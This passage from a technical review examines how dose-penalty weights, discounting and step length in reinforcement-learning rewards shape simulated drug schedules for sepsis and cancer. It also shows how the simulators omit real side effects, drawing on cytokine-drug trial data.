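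Untreated, the virtual patient dies with the infection out of control. Bara and colleagues looked for the doses over one week that minimise the running total of

100P + 5N + 30D + 10C + u_p + 50u_a

plus a small charge for the patient's condition at the end. The maximum doses were 0.5 for the first drug and 0.62 for the second. The best schedule opens with the inflammatory drug at its maximum for about half an hour, to help clear the infection. The anti-inflammatory drug follows almost at once, at its maximum for about an hour. It then enters a singular arc that lasts from 2.4 to 23.9 hours after the start, with a low and gradually falling dose. After that the patient receives nothing and recovers.

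The singular arc, a day of continuously adjusted low doses, is hard to deliver, so Bara and colleagues tried giving no drug during that period. The patient still recovered, but tissue damage rose higher before then. They suggested a compromise of about four fixed dose levels.

Halving the maximum doses kept both drugs at the new maximum for longer. The singular arc started later, at 3.4 hours, and ended at 21.0 hours. The total cost rose from 2,105 to 2,470, which the paper attributes to extra tissue damage. Capping the dosing rate therefore does not by itself shorten treatment.

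They had also wanted the inflammatory mediators to stay below 0.5 and the anti-inflammatory ones below 0.62. The objective already put a price on both mediators and on both drugs, yet the anti-inflammatory mediators exceeded their limit, even with the maximum doses halved. Bara and colleagues had to add the limits as explicit constraints, which raised the cost from 2,105 to 2,393. A price makes high levels less attractive without ruling them out. (The limits came from simulations and from mathematical analysis of the model, not from toxicity data.)

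The squared objective gave a similar sequence of doses:

| Objective | Inflammatory drug at maximum | Anti-inflammatory drug at maximum | Adjusted dosing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, no mediator limits | about 30 minutes | about 1 hour | 2.4 to 23.9 hours |
| L1, with mediator limits | about 20 minutes | about 1 hour | singular arc from 2.2 to 4.0 hours |
| Squared, with mediator limits | about 20 minutes | about 70 minutes | 2.2 to 17.7 hours |

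In the last row, the dose for most of the final period is the one that holds the anti-inflammatory mediators at 0.62. This makes the dose jump abruptly, although a squared penalty would normally make it change smoothly. Bara and colleagues concluded that the choice of objective made no noticeable difference to how the drugs were given.

The comparison does not isolate the drug penalty, because the squared objective also squared the infection, the damage and the mediators, and it used different weights. The penalty on the inflammatory drug was also tiny. Half an hour at a dose of 0.5 adds about 0.25 to a total of 2,105, so the disease determines the opening dose and the form of the penalty hardly matters. The opening hour of the anti-inflammatory drug, with its weight of 50, adds about 31. The similarity between the treatments suggests that any reasonable treatment in this model must boost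 inflammation first and then suppress it, but not that the two penalties are interchangeable when the penalty has a large influence on the decision.

### When the schedules differ

Lefevre, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal control of multiple myeloma assuming drug resistance and off-target effects*, found much larger differences. Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the bone marrow, and the drug in their model, daratumumab, attacks cells that carry the protein CD38. Cancer cells can escape by losing the protein, and the drug also kills some healthy cells. The linear objective added the dose to the amount of cancer, while the squared one added the squares of the two.

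In a simplified model without drug resistance or harm to healthy cells, the linear objective produced a period at the maximum dose followed by no treatment, while the squared objective produced a high dose that tapered gradually. In the full model, the linear schedule started at the maximum, dropped to a lower dose during a singular arc, then stopped abruptly. The lower dose gives cancer cells time to regain CD38, which makes them vulnerable again. The squared schedule still tapered, and adding drug resistance barely changed its overall form.

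The linear penalty produced other schedules in other settings. When the drug killed healthy cells as readily as the vulnerable cancer cells, the best plan was a period at full dose, a complete break and a second, shorter period at full dose. When the drug was somewhat less harmful, the cancer cells changed slowly and there was no immune response, the best plan alternated short bursts at full dose with long breaks indefinitely.

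Lefevre and colleagues prefer the linear objective because the squared one barely penalises prolonged low-dose treatment. They point out that the price of the drug, at least, is linear in the dose, and they found little support in the literature for a health burden that rises faster than the dose. The taper under the squared objective therefore comes partly from the penalty. Under the linear objective, a long period of low dosing must have a biological cause, since the penalty per unit of drug is the same at every dose. Their parameters do not come from patient data, so the timings are no guide to treating myeloma, but the argument about the penalties does not depend on them.

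### What carries over to a neural network

All these schedules come from researchers who knew the equations of their model and solved for the best doses. A learned policy has to approximate the best doses from noisy returns, but the same incentive applies. Random variation between patients replaces b with its average, and a drug is still worth giving only where that average exceeds λ. The squared penalty also still penalises small doses lightly. The exact hours in the schedules do not apply to a learned policy, because they depend on each model.

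Seyde and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots and found that policies free to choose any strength of action often used the extremes. Policies restricted to the two extremes generally performed about as well. In one task, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it, and the reward included a penalty for strong actions. The unrestricted policy used extreme actions for the swing and almost none for the balancing. Adding a squared penalty and a penalty on changes in action from one time step to the next made a four-legged robot's actions smaller and smoother but lowered its score on the original task. These experiments did not compare an absolute-value penalty with a squared one, so the prediction of zero and full-strength actions under L1 remains theoretical for this setting.

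A network can also fail to learn a bang-bang schedule when that is the best one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Non-Markovian Cellular Population Dynamics*, Kratz and Adamczyk (2024) studied cells that become resistant under a drug and recover their sensitivity when it stops. Their objective did not penalise drug use, and they proved that the best schedule uses only the full dose or none. An algorithm that chose between on and off learned to treat for a while and then pulse the drug. PPO and SAC, two popular algorithms that could choose any dose, did considerably worse. They learned the opening period of treatment, briefly tried pulsing and then settled on an average dose for the rest of the episode. Kratz and Adamczyk suspect that learning signals fade near the limits of the dose range. SAC also rewards randomness in its actions, which makes a strict on-off rule harder to learn.

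This weakens the inference Lefevre and colleagues draw from low doses. A long period at a moderate dose suggests a biological cause when the schedule is computed under a linear penalty, but in a neural-network policy it may only mean that training failed to find the switches.

Errors in estimating a drug's benefit also affect the dose more under L1. Suppose that benefit is proportional to dose, λ is 0.5, the maximum dose is 1 and the true benefit per unit is 0.52. Under L1, an estimate of 0.47 leads to no drug and an estimate of 0.57 to the full dose. With a squared penalty, the dose would move only from 0.47 to 0.57. But the L1 policy that wrongly gives no drug loses only 0.02 points. Two training runs can therefore reach nearly the same return with very different doses, and you can't detect this from the return alone. Singular arcs are especially prone to this problem because a small change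 in dose along them barely affects the return.

Even with an L1 penalty, a network that outputs a continuous number will seldom output exactly 0, and a smooth approximation of the return rounds off the penalty's sharp corner there. Random exploration can round it off too. If an action that can be positive or negative varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving that average from 0 to 0.02 raises the mean L1 penalty by only about 0.0016λ, compared with 0.02λ without the randomness. For such small actions, the penalty behaves much like a squared one. The 2018 sepsis policy's use of every drug at every step is therefore weak evidence that each drug's benefit outweighed its penalty.

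Long intervals between decisions also matter. The mathematics behind the switching function assumes that the dose can change at any moment, and Seyde and colleagues note that it needs extra conditions when the dose can change only at fixed steps. They found their steps short enough for the theory to be a good approximation. But a policy that fixes the dose for six hours may do best with an intermediate dose, because a full one could help for the first hour and overshoot during the rest.

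Finally, a penalty can stop a policy from learning its task. When Seyde and colleagues rewarded their robots only for success and penalised action, the policies that could choose weak or zero actions learned to do almost nothing and never solved the task. Policies forced to use extreme actions did solve it, because they could not reduce the penalty by holding still. A dosing policy could fail in the same way if patients rarely recover during its training, because withholding the drug is then the surest way to increase its reward. The damage term in the sepsis rewards lowers this risk.

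## How heavy should the penalty be?

The penalty weight λ sets how many points of outcome reward a unit of drug must add to be worth giving. The same λ can be heavy or light, depending on how many points a life is worth in the reward, how many units make up a course of treatment, and when the points are awarded.

### What a unit of drug has to achieve

In the sepsis reward that Petersen and colleagues used in 2018, recovery adds 250 points and death subtracts 250, a difference of 500. Leaving aside discounting and the damage term, the penalty for a course of D units is λD points, so the course is worth giving only if it raises the chance of recovery by more than λD/500. With λ = 1, a course of 50 units must save more than one patient in ten. A course of 500 units could at best leave the expected reward unchanged, and only if it turned certain death into certain recovery.

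Multiplying every term of a reward by ten does not change how the policy trades dose against recovery. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore treat only the ratios between weights as meaningful. A λ of 1 is a heavy penalty when the reward for recovery is 10 but a trivial one when it is 100,000.

The right λ also depends on the units of dose. Recording a drug in milligrams instead of grams makes every dose value a thousand times larger, so λ has to be a thousand times smaller to keep the penalty the same. The number of drugs matters too, because the L1 norm adds up their doses. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.25 points per step for holding one drug at 0.25, and 3 points for holding all 12 at that level. A researcher who adds drugs to a simulator and keeps the old λ penalises full combination treatment more heavily, whether or not the combination is more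 toxic.

In their study of antibiotic prescribing, Lee and Liu warn against using weights to rank the importance of terms that have different scales, and their own reward is an example. For half of the simulated prescribers, treatment efficacy has a weight of 1.9 and cost a weight of 0.3. The broad-spectrum drug has a cost of 3.0, which comes to 0.9 points after weighting. But the efficacy term, which appears to reward treatment, also deducts 80 for giving that drug to a mildly ill patient. After weighting, that deduction comes to 152 points, the strongest penalty on the drug.

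### Discounting in the 2018 sepsis reward

Petersen and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, which halves the value of a reward every 69 steps, or about 32 simulated hours. Late in training, a typical episode lasted roughly 500 steps. Seen from the start of treatment, a recovery after 500 steps is worth

250 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 points

and a dose that costs 1 point per step adds up to

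1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 99 points.

The penalty outweighs the reward for recovery by about sixty to one. Treatment that never ends and loses c points per step has a total discounted penalty of c/(1 − 0.99), or 100c. If c is more than 2.5, this treatment scores below immediate death, which scores −250. Giving all 12 drugs at full strength loses 12 points per step, for a total of −1,200.

Most deaths are not immediate, and discounting shrinks their cost as well. Suppose a patient will certainly die after n steps without treatment and certainly recover after N steps with it, at D units per step. Treating scores higher only if

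λD × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) < 250 × (γᴺ + γⁿ)

The left side is the total dose penalty. The right side is the value of the recovery plus the value of avoiding the death. For a patient who would die after 200 steps, or about four days, the highest λ at which one unit per step is still worth giving is:

| Steps of treatment until recovery | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
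| 500 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Petersen and colleagues chose a λ of 1, which is nearly three times the break-even value at γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, so letting this patient die would earn a higher return than curing them.

### How far the damage term restores the balance

The damage term adds 100 points times any fall in damage and subtracts the same for a rise. Suppose damage is measured as a fraction of its maximum and the patient starts at 0.5. Recovery then adds about 50 points in total, and a rise to the fatal threshold of 0.8 subtracts 30. The term therefore widens the difference in points between recovery and death by about 80, whatever the starting damage.

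Discounting reduces this as well. If damage falls steadily over the 500 steps of treatment, the term is worth 9.9 points at the start. If it rises steadily over the 200 steps before an untreated death, the term subtracts 13.0. The two returns are then:

treatment and recovery: 1.6 + 9.9 − 99.3 = −87.8

no treatment and death: −33.5 − 13.0 = −46.5

The damage term raises the break-even λ from 0.35 to 0.58, which is not enough, so death still scores higher. The term makes more difference for patients who are closer to death. Without it, the cure scores higher only if the untreated patient would die within about 93 steps (44 hours), and the term extends that limit to about 125 steps (59 hours). When endless treatment is compared with immediate death, the break-even penalty rises from 2.5 points per step to at most 3.3.

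Petersen and colleagues wanted recovery or death to dominate the reward, but by this arithmetic they do so only near the end of the episode. The policy still cured almost every simulated patient, for several possible reasons. The paper gives the penalty only to an order of magnitude, one point per step, and at a third of that a course of treatment would lose about 33 points instead of 99. The training patients also had a 54% chance of recovering without cytokine drugs, so the choice was not between certain death and certain cure. The incentives also change as the illness proceeds. A death ten steps away counts as −226 points, so a program that had put off treatment would have a strong incentive to start, provided the drugs still worked by then. A recovery 100 steps away is worth 92 points, enough for the program to learn the last part of a cure first.

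Some researchers would remove the discounting. *Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* argues that treatment rewards should not be discounted, because a decision at any time can determine a patient's health. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats discounting as an aid to training that does not belong in the definition of an episodic task. Without discounting, a patient who recovers after 500 steps penalised at 1 point each scores 250 − 500 = −250, the same as one who dies untreated, and only the 80 points from the damage term favour the cure. Long episodes are therefore a problem even without discounting. For survival to outweigh any possible dose over 1,000 steps, the penalty for 12,000 units would have to be less than the 500-point gap between survival and death, which requires a λ below about 0.04.

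### When decisions come more often

The reward that Cockrell and colleagues used in 2022 is better balanced. Their policy set the doses of six drugs every six hours, so it made 84 decisions in 21 days. With λ = 1, giving all six drugs at full strength throughout incurs a penalty of 84 × 6 = 504 points, against a gap of about 2,000 between recovery and death. If the policy made a decision every hour and λ stayed at 1, there would be 504 decisions, and the penalty for the same treatment would be six times as large, at 3,024 points, which exceeds the gap between recovery and death.

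When decisions are made every hour instead of every six hours, dividing λ by six restores the total penalty. The discount factor also needs adjusting because it applies once per decision. A factor of 0.99 every six hours corresponds to 0.99^(1/6), or about 0.998, every hour. If the factor stayed at 0.99 with hourly decisions, a recovery after 21 days would count for 0.6% of its value instead of 43%.

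This correction is necessary when the action is a rate or a strength, as in the sepsis simulator. When the action is an amount, such as milligrams per injection, each hourly dose is a sixth as large, so the L1 penalty adds up to the same total without changing λ.

A safer method is to define the penalty per unit of time from the beginning. Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the whole running cost, including a dose penalty with a weight of 4,000, by the length of the time step, which is a tenth of a year. Halving the step would halve the penalty per decision and double the number of decisions. (They took the weight itself from earlier studies.)

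Frost and colleagues handle irregular intervals with a similar rule. If a decision lasts for Δt time steps, its reward is the discounted sum of the rewards p₁, p₂ and so on from those steps:

p₁ + γp₂ + … + γ^(Δt−1)p_Δt

Later rewards are then multiplied by γ^Δt, so discounting depends on elapsed time, not the number of decisions. Their insulin reward has no dose penalty. If it penalised dose at each ten-minute step, holding a dose for two hours would incur the same total penalty as choosing it twelve times in a row.

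Rescaling will matter more as sepsis researchers move away from the usual four-hour step. Sun and Tang obtained their best overall results with steps of one and two hours. A penalty on infusion rate copied from a four-hour reward would be four times as heavy with one-hour steps. Readers therefore cannot judge a published λ without the discount factor and the step length. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* closely examined ten papers on self-driving and found that only one thoroughly described the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

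### Matching magnitudes

Petersen and colleagues' rule sets the penalty at each step to about a hundredth of the final reward. It is quick to apply and needs no data on toxicity. Applying the same ratio to a whole 500-step course at one unit per step would allow a total penalty of 2.5 points, so λ would be 0.005, or 200 times smaller. With a weight that small, errors in the critic's estimates may be larger than the penalty, and the penalty may then have no effect on training.

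However the weight is chosen, a few hand-made cases can reveal a bad one before training starts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of nine published rewards scored the crash higher. A second test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. For all nine rewards, that rate was no lower than the estimated crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. For a dosing policy, the equivalent cases are a cure after long treatment and a death without treatment, as in the calculations above.

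### Sweeping the weight

Another approach is to train policies at several values of λ, plot total dose against mortality, and let clinicians choose a point on the curve. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotics with the reward

ω × (1 if the drug works against the patient's bacteria) + (1 − ω) × (1 if the drug is first-line)

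Doctors prefer to hold second-line drugs in reserve. Choosing one is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of effective treatment by more than (1 − ω)/ω, which is about 11 percentage points at ω = 0.9 and about 5 at ω = 0.95. Varying ω produces a set of policies, and a doctor can see directly how large a gain justifies a second-line drug under each one.

A sweep can miss good policies. Suppose that the possible policies for sepsis are these:

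| Policy | Total dose | Mortality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40% |
| B | 50 | 25% |
| C | 100 | 5% |

When recovery scores 500 points more than death, B scores higher than A only if λ is below 1.5, and higher than C only if λ is above 2. No λ meets both conditions, so B never scores highest, though a hospital with a limited supply of the drug might want B. A cap on total dose could select B.

Training noise can also distort the curve. Lee and Liu trained policies at several strengths of a penalty on antibiotic resistance, and the policy with the heaviest penalty ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the others. Because the study evaluated only one trained policy at each strength, this may be an effect of the reward or an accident of training. A sweep of penalty strengths therefore needs several training runs at each value. It should also include a penalty of zero, as in *Transformer-Based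 Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), where removing a toxicity penalty made dose selection more accurate but harmed more patients.

Designers can choose λ from a published curve, or they can adjust it by trial and error until a policy looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight self-driving teams that described their methods for the paper had used trial and error. Weights found that way may suit only the algorithm and training time used in the experiment, and designers can use them without stating which trade-off they represent.

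### Asking for acceptable trades

Clinicians can't be expected to know what λ should be, but they can say how many lives would justify a course of treatment. If a ten-day course uses 50 units and they would want it to save at least five more patients in a thousand, then, without discounting,

λ = 500 × 0.005/50 = 0.05

Shi and Knox propose finding weights through a series of hypothetical choices, which they compare to "would you rather" questions. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the next question divides what remains. If the only unknown is λ, between 0 and 1, the first question could be whether 50 more units of drug are worth giving to save five more patients in a hundred. A yes means that λ is below 0.5, and the next question would lower the benefit to 2.5 in a hundred. Seven consistent answers narrow the range to less than 0.01.

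Real answers are less consistent, especially when the options are close. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), a simulated clinician makes random errors more often when the options are closer in value. The clinician's weights also vary between patients, with movement symptoms counting for less at older ages, so a single λ may be wrong for some patients even if it is right on average.

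*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) lets a patient's questionnaire answers set the balance at each stage of treatment:

utility = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S

Here F is efficacy and S is the toxicity outcome, which must be scored so that higher is better. H is the patient's preference, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The two outcomes count equally at H = 0, and efficacy counts about five times as much as toxicity at H = 1. Patients and doctors may also disagree, and a single λ doesn't show whose preference prevailed. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* models their conflicting preferences explicitly.

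### Pricing harm in years of healthy life

Health economists measure benefit and harm in a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as less. If surviving sepsis gains a patient ten QALYs, the 500-point gap in the 2018 reward makes each QALY worth 50 points. A simulated day has about 51 steps, so λ = 1 subtracts about 51 points, before discounting, for one day of one drug at full strength. That penalty is equivalent to losing about a year of healthy life. If the true harm were 0.01 QALYs per day, or nearly four days of full health, λ should be about 0.01.

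Researchers use QALYs mainly for chronic disease. In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy for high blood pressure chooses up to five drugs at half or standard dose. Its reward is the quality-of-life weight for the patient's condition minus a medication penalty in QALYs. *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process* converts QALYs into money, using the amount society would pay for one, and subtracts the cost of the medication, so the drug's price needs no separate weight. *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* describes a model that adjusts doses for older cancer patients to maximise QALYs, with a reward that includes both symptom relief and toxicity.

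Episode length remains a problem even with a common unit. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, modelled blood-pressure treatment for some 30 million adults who had several nearly equivalent options. Compared with choosing the best option, always choosing the one with the fewest current medications reduced QALYs by an average of 0.0030, about one day of healthy life. It gained 0.00053 QALYs during the ten-year treatment plan, partly because fewer drugs are less of a burden, but lost 0.0035 afterwards, when the patients were in worse health. A reward that stopped at ten years would have left out the later loss.

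Expressing a penalty in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) makes it easier to defend because others can check the harm it assumes. But someone still has to estimate that harm from evidence outside the simulator, and for a drug no patient has taken, the estimate is a guess.

### When preferences change after training

Even a well-chosen λ may not suit the next hospital or patient. Someone receiving palliative care may accept less tumour shrinkage in return for fewer side effects. In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) present a method that learns a simple model of how patients respond to treatment, which can then be used to plan a new policy whenever the weights change.

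The usual way to fit such a model is to make its predictions as accurate as possible. But a simple model can't get everything right, and it may be accurate about things that don't affect the choice of treatment. Decision-focused learning instead selects the model whose recommended treatments get the highest return in the full simulator. But this selection depends on one reward. If that reward barely penalises side effects, a model that predicts them badly can still be selected, and its recommendations will be poor for a patient who wants to avoid them.

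Sharma and colleagues' robust version averages the return over a range of weights, while requiring good performance under the original ones. They tested it on a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours treated with the chemotherapy drug temozolomide. At each step the policy gives the drug or withholds it. The reward is

w × (tumour reward) + (1 − w) × (−0.5 × drug concentration)

so the penalty falls on the concentration in the body and not on the dose itself. The factor of 0.5 came from the simulator's creators, who kept it because it led to enough tumour shrinkage. The original weight was w = 0.75, and the robust method also prepared for every w from 0.5 to 1. Relative to the tumour reward, the penalty on a unit of concentration is 0.5(1 − w)/w, which is about 0.17 at the original weight and ranges from 0.5 down to zero.

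The benefit was largest for patients who could tolerate little treatment. With only four to six doses, policies from the robust model shrank the tumour's average diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients with a high tolerance, both models achieved about a 50% reduction. Under the original weights, the robust model lost very little performance.

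The fitted models may explain why. The ordinary decision-focused model predicts that drug concentration falls as treatment goes on, other things being equal, and tends to treat more aggressively. The robust one predicts that concentration rises, and also overestimates how much of the drug carries over from one step to the next, so it holds back later doses when the penalty is high. Both predictions are inaccurate. A model fitted for accuracy shows no effect of time on concentration, and its typical error for concentration is about a twelfth of the robust model's. Sharma and colleagues chose simple models partly so that doctors could inspect them, but a doctor who read the robust model as a description of the drug would be misled.

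The method also needs the full simulator during training and a plausible range of weights from an expert. Within that range, changing the penalty is quick, because planning with the simple model took less than a second, compared with hours to train a neural-network policy. The method does not determine which weight to use for a particular patient.

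## Which harms do simulators leave out, and can dose stand in for them?

Every method of setting λ assumes that dose is a fair measure of the harm missing from the simulator. For drugs that act on cytokines, patient trials suggest that it often isn't. One of these drugs was well tolerated up to one dose and dangerous at the next dose tested. The same drug was far more toxic when a trial left out one of the injections.

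### Why simulators omit side effects

Researchers build a treatment simulator to answer a question about a disease, and they include what the question needs. Cockrell and An (2018), in *Examining the controllability of sepsis using genetic algorithms on an agent-based model*, used the IIRABM to ask whether any sequence of cytokine treatments could control sepsis. They argued that the model is simpler than a human immune system, so anyone who can't control the model can't expect to control the immune system. Side effects would only make control harder, so leaving them out doesn't weaken that argument. But controlling the model doesn't show that the same treatment would work in patients. Cockrell and An acknowledge that a treatment found in the model is only as valid as the model, and the same is true of the policy that Petersen and colleagues trained on it.

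Other sepsis simulators are just as selective. In *An In-Silico Study on the Design of Biological Controllers for Sepsis Regulation*, Dankwa, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) built theirs around macrophages, immune cells that can either promote inflammation or help to repair tissue. In *Systems engineering medicine*, Parker and Clermont (2010) expected quick early progress from models that only imitate the overall course of an illness, but thought more widely useful treatments would need models of the underlying physiology.

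Computing time is another limit. Cockrell and An needed about four minutes to simulate 90 days of one patient's illness, and a single search for a good treatment could take a million processor-hours. Adding a heart, a liver and kidneys to the model would slow every run.

Data on harms are also scarce. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a hundred, a trial that gives it to 49 patients has a 61% chance of recording no such reaction. In sepsis, doctors struggle to tell a drug's harms from those of the disease. *Precision Immunotherapy to Improve Sepsis Outcomes*, by Giamarellos-Bourboulis, Kotsaki and colleagues, reports a trial of two immune drugs that had 276 patients in its main analysis and recorded 1,069 serious adverse events. Only a small proportion had a probable or possible link to the drugs, according to CHEST Physician's *Precision immunotherapy for sepsis improves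 early organ dysfunction, study shows*.

Some harms appear in organs that a model of the immune system wouldn't normally include, or long after the simulated illness has ended. Long-term use of etanercept, an arthritis drug that blocks the cytokine TNF, can cause severe and sometimes fatal infections, according to *Past, Present and (Foreseeable) Future of Biological Anti-TNF Alpha Therapy*. *The Immunobiological Agents for Treatment of Antiglomerular Basement Membrane Disease* describes a patient who developed an autoimmune kidney disease after 12 months of weekly etanercept. One case can't prove that the drug caused the disease, but a simulation that ends after 21 or 90 days can't show a harm that takes a year to appear.

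There are no data for most combinations of drugs. Cockrell and An allowed nine settings for each of 12 targets, which makes 9¹² (about 280 billion) possible treatments at a single time point. Doctors have never given most of these treatments, so nobody has observed their side effects.

### What the two sepsis models lack

The IIRABM and the four-variable model that Bara and colleagues used both include harm from the immune response itself. Too much inflammation damages tissue, and too little lets the infection grow. But both represent a drug only as a change in immune signals, so they omit most of what a real drug does in the body:

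| Feature | IIRABM | Four-variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a dose | Changes the cytokine level that a cell sets | Adds to a pool of mediators |
| Absorption and clearance of the drug | None | None, though the mediators themselves decay |
| Organs | One stretch of vessel lining with a damage total | One damage marker for the whole body |
| Blood pressure and breathing | None | None |
| Red blood cells and platelets | None | None |
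| Allergic reactions to the drug | None | None |
| Interactions between drugs | Only through the simulated immune response | Only through the four variables |
| Unit of dose | Strength from −1 to 1 | Arbitrary |

Cockrell and An describe their interventions as theoretical drug targets, not actual drugs, and say dose-dependent effects and half-lives are beyond the scope of their work. In the 2022 study with six mediators, Cockrell and colleagues assumed that each intervention acts for exactly six hours. The antibodies and fusion proteins that doctors use against cytokines usually stay in the blood for days. A drug with a half-life of four days would still be at 96% of its initial level six hours later, when the next decision is made. Repeating the same dose at every decision would eventually raise the level to about 24 times that from a single dose. The learned policy switched between inhibiting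 and augmenting TNF, but such a drug would keep acting after the switch.

Cockrell and colleagues plan to add tissue swelling and to connect the IIRABM to models of blood pressure, heart output and oxygen exchange. Simulating the immune cells in more detail would not capture the missing side effects, because the model would still have no heart or lungs.

In the four-variable model, a drug doesn't even have an identity. The inflammatory variable N combines activated immune cells with the cytokines they release, and the anti-inflammatory variable C combines cortisol, interleukin-10 and another cytokine. Nobody can look up the side effects of a drug that raises N. The model does include an equation for tissue damage D:

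dD/dt = k f⁶/(x⁶ + f⁶) − μD

Here f is the level of inflammation after the anti-inflammatory mediators have weakened it, x is the level that produces damage at half the maximum rate, and k and μ are constants. Damage forms at about 1.5% of the maximum rate when f is half of x, and at 98% when f is twice x. The harm in this model therefore has something close to a threshold, which a penalty proportional to dose would imitate poorly.

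Simulated treatments can also do harm within the IIRABM, and the outcome term already reflects that harm. One of the treatments that Cockrell and An's search selected, a single course of about 12 hours, raised mortality from 82% to 95%. The search had scored treatments on damage and infection soon after the last dose, and this one scored well. In another case, a simulated patient responded unusually strongly to a signal that raises the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and the treatment made the resulting inflammation worse. Replacing the last five of the planned treatment's eight stages reduced this patient's chance of dying from 75% to 8%.

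### Harm in trials of cytokine drugs

TNFR:Fc is a soluble form of a TNF receptor. It binds TNF in the blood and neutralises it. The drug had prevented deaths in animals with bacterial infections before researchers tested it in 141 patients with septic shock. *Treatment of septic shock with the tumor necrosis factor receptor:Fc fusion protein* (1996) reports the randomised trial, in which each patient received one infusion of placebo or of the drug at one of three doses:

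| Dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Patients | Deaths within 28 days | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (placebo) | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| 0.15 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 0.45 | 29 | 14 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 49 | 26 | 53% |

Mortality rose with dose (p = 0.02), and differences in how ill the patients were at the start did not explain the rise. If harm were proportional to dose, a straight line between the placebo and highest-dose groups would predict 37% mortality at the middle dose. Observed mortality was 48%, but with only 29 patients in that group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 66%. The trial therefore can't distinguish a straight line from a threshold between the low and middle doses.

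Doctors later used the drug to treat arthritis, under the name etanercept. The middle dose in the sepsis trial was about 32 mg for a 70 kg patient. *Past, Present and (Foreseeable) Future* describes an arthritis trial in which patients injected 10 or 25 mg under the skin for six months. At the higher dose, 40% improved substantially, compared with 4% on placebo. Although the two trials gave the drug by different routes and on different schedules, similar amounts seem to have very different consequences in different patients, and a penalty on dose alone is the same for everyone.

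Other drugs that block TNF did not show the same steady rise in deaths. *Assessing Monoclonal and Polyclonal Antibodies in Sepsis and Septic Shock* reviews two trials that compared doses of mouse antibodies against TNF. In the larger trial, with 994 patients, mortality was 33.1% on placebo, 29.5% at 7.5 mg/kg and 31.3% at 15 mg/kg. In the other, it was 39.5% on placebo, 31.5% at 3 mg/kg and 42.4% at 15 mg/kg. Neither trial established a survival benefit at 28 days. In *p55 tumor necrosis factor receptor fusion protein*, a fusion protein made from a different TNF receptor did not reduce mortality overall, although deaths tended to be fewer among patients with severe sepsis who received 0.083 mg/kg. A later, larger trial of that drug found mortality of 27% on the drug and 28% on placebo.

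The extra deaths on TNFR:Fc may have come from the drug's intended action, blocking TNF, rather than from a separate side effect. Animals clear microbes less well when a drug blocks TNF, according to the review *The Immune Response*, so uncontrolled infection may have killed the patients, though the trial did not establish why they died. The IIRABM includes both TNF and the infection, so it could in principle reproduce deaths caused this way. A dose penalty would then count the same harm twice.

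The trial by Giamarellos-Bourboulis and colleagues gives better evidence of harms that the simulators can't show. Patients with overactive inflammation received anakinra, which blocks interleukin-1, and patients with a suppressed immune response received interferon-gamma. Organ function improved by the target amount in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of those on placebo. According to The Bottom Line's *Immunosep*, 43.5% of treated patients and 49.7% of those on placebo had died by day 28, a difference that could be due to chance. Anaemia was more common with anakinra, and bleeding was more common with interferon-gamma, particularly in patients with low platelet counts.

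The six-mediator policy from 2022 inhibited interleukin-1 throughout and augmented interferon-gamma almost throughout. In the trial, each treated patient received only one of these two treatments, depending on blood tests. The IIRABM has no red blood cells or platelets, so a policy trained on it cannot learn that one drug may cause anaemia and the other bleeding, or that the bleeding mainly affects patients with few platelets.

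### An ovarian cancer simulator without toxicity

Murphy, Nasir-Moin and colleagues (2021), in *Patient level simulation and reinforcement learning to discover novel strategies*, built a simulator from the records of 225 women who had died after treatment for ovarian cancer. Each month, a reinforcement learning program chose from 107 drugs and drug combinations. Two statistical models fitted to the records gave the chance that the patient would die and, if she survived, the chance of remission. The reward was +1 for each month of survival and −1 for death.

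Neither the reward nor the description of the patient included toxicity. If enough patients had taken a drug that often killed, its effect might have shown up as shorter survival, but a drug could cause constant nausea or nerve damage without lowering the reward.

After about 50,000 simulated patients, the program began giving aldesleukin, a manufactured form of interleukin-2, almost continuously. Mean survival rose from 32.3 months at the start of training to 42.9 at the end. At high doses, aldesleukin can make small blood vessels leak, which lowers blood pressure and reduces blood flow to organs. Doctors therefore give high doses in short courses with close monitoring.

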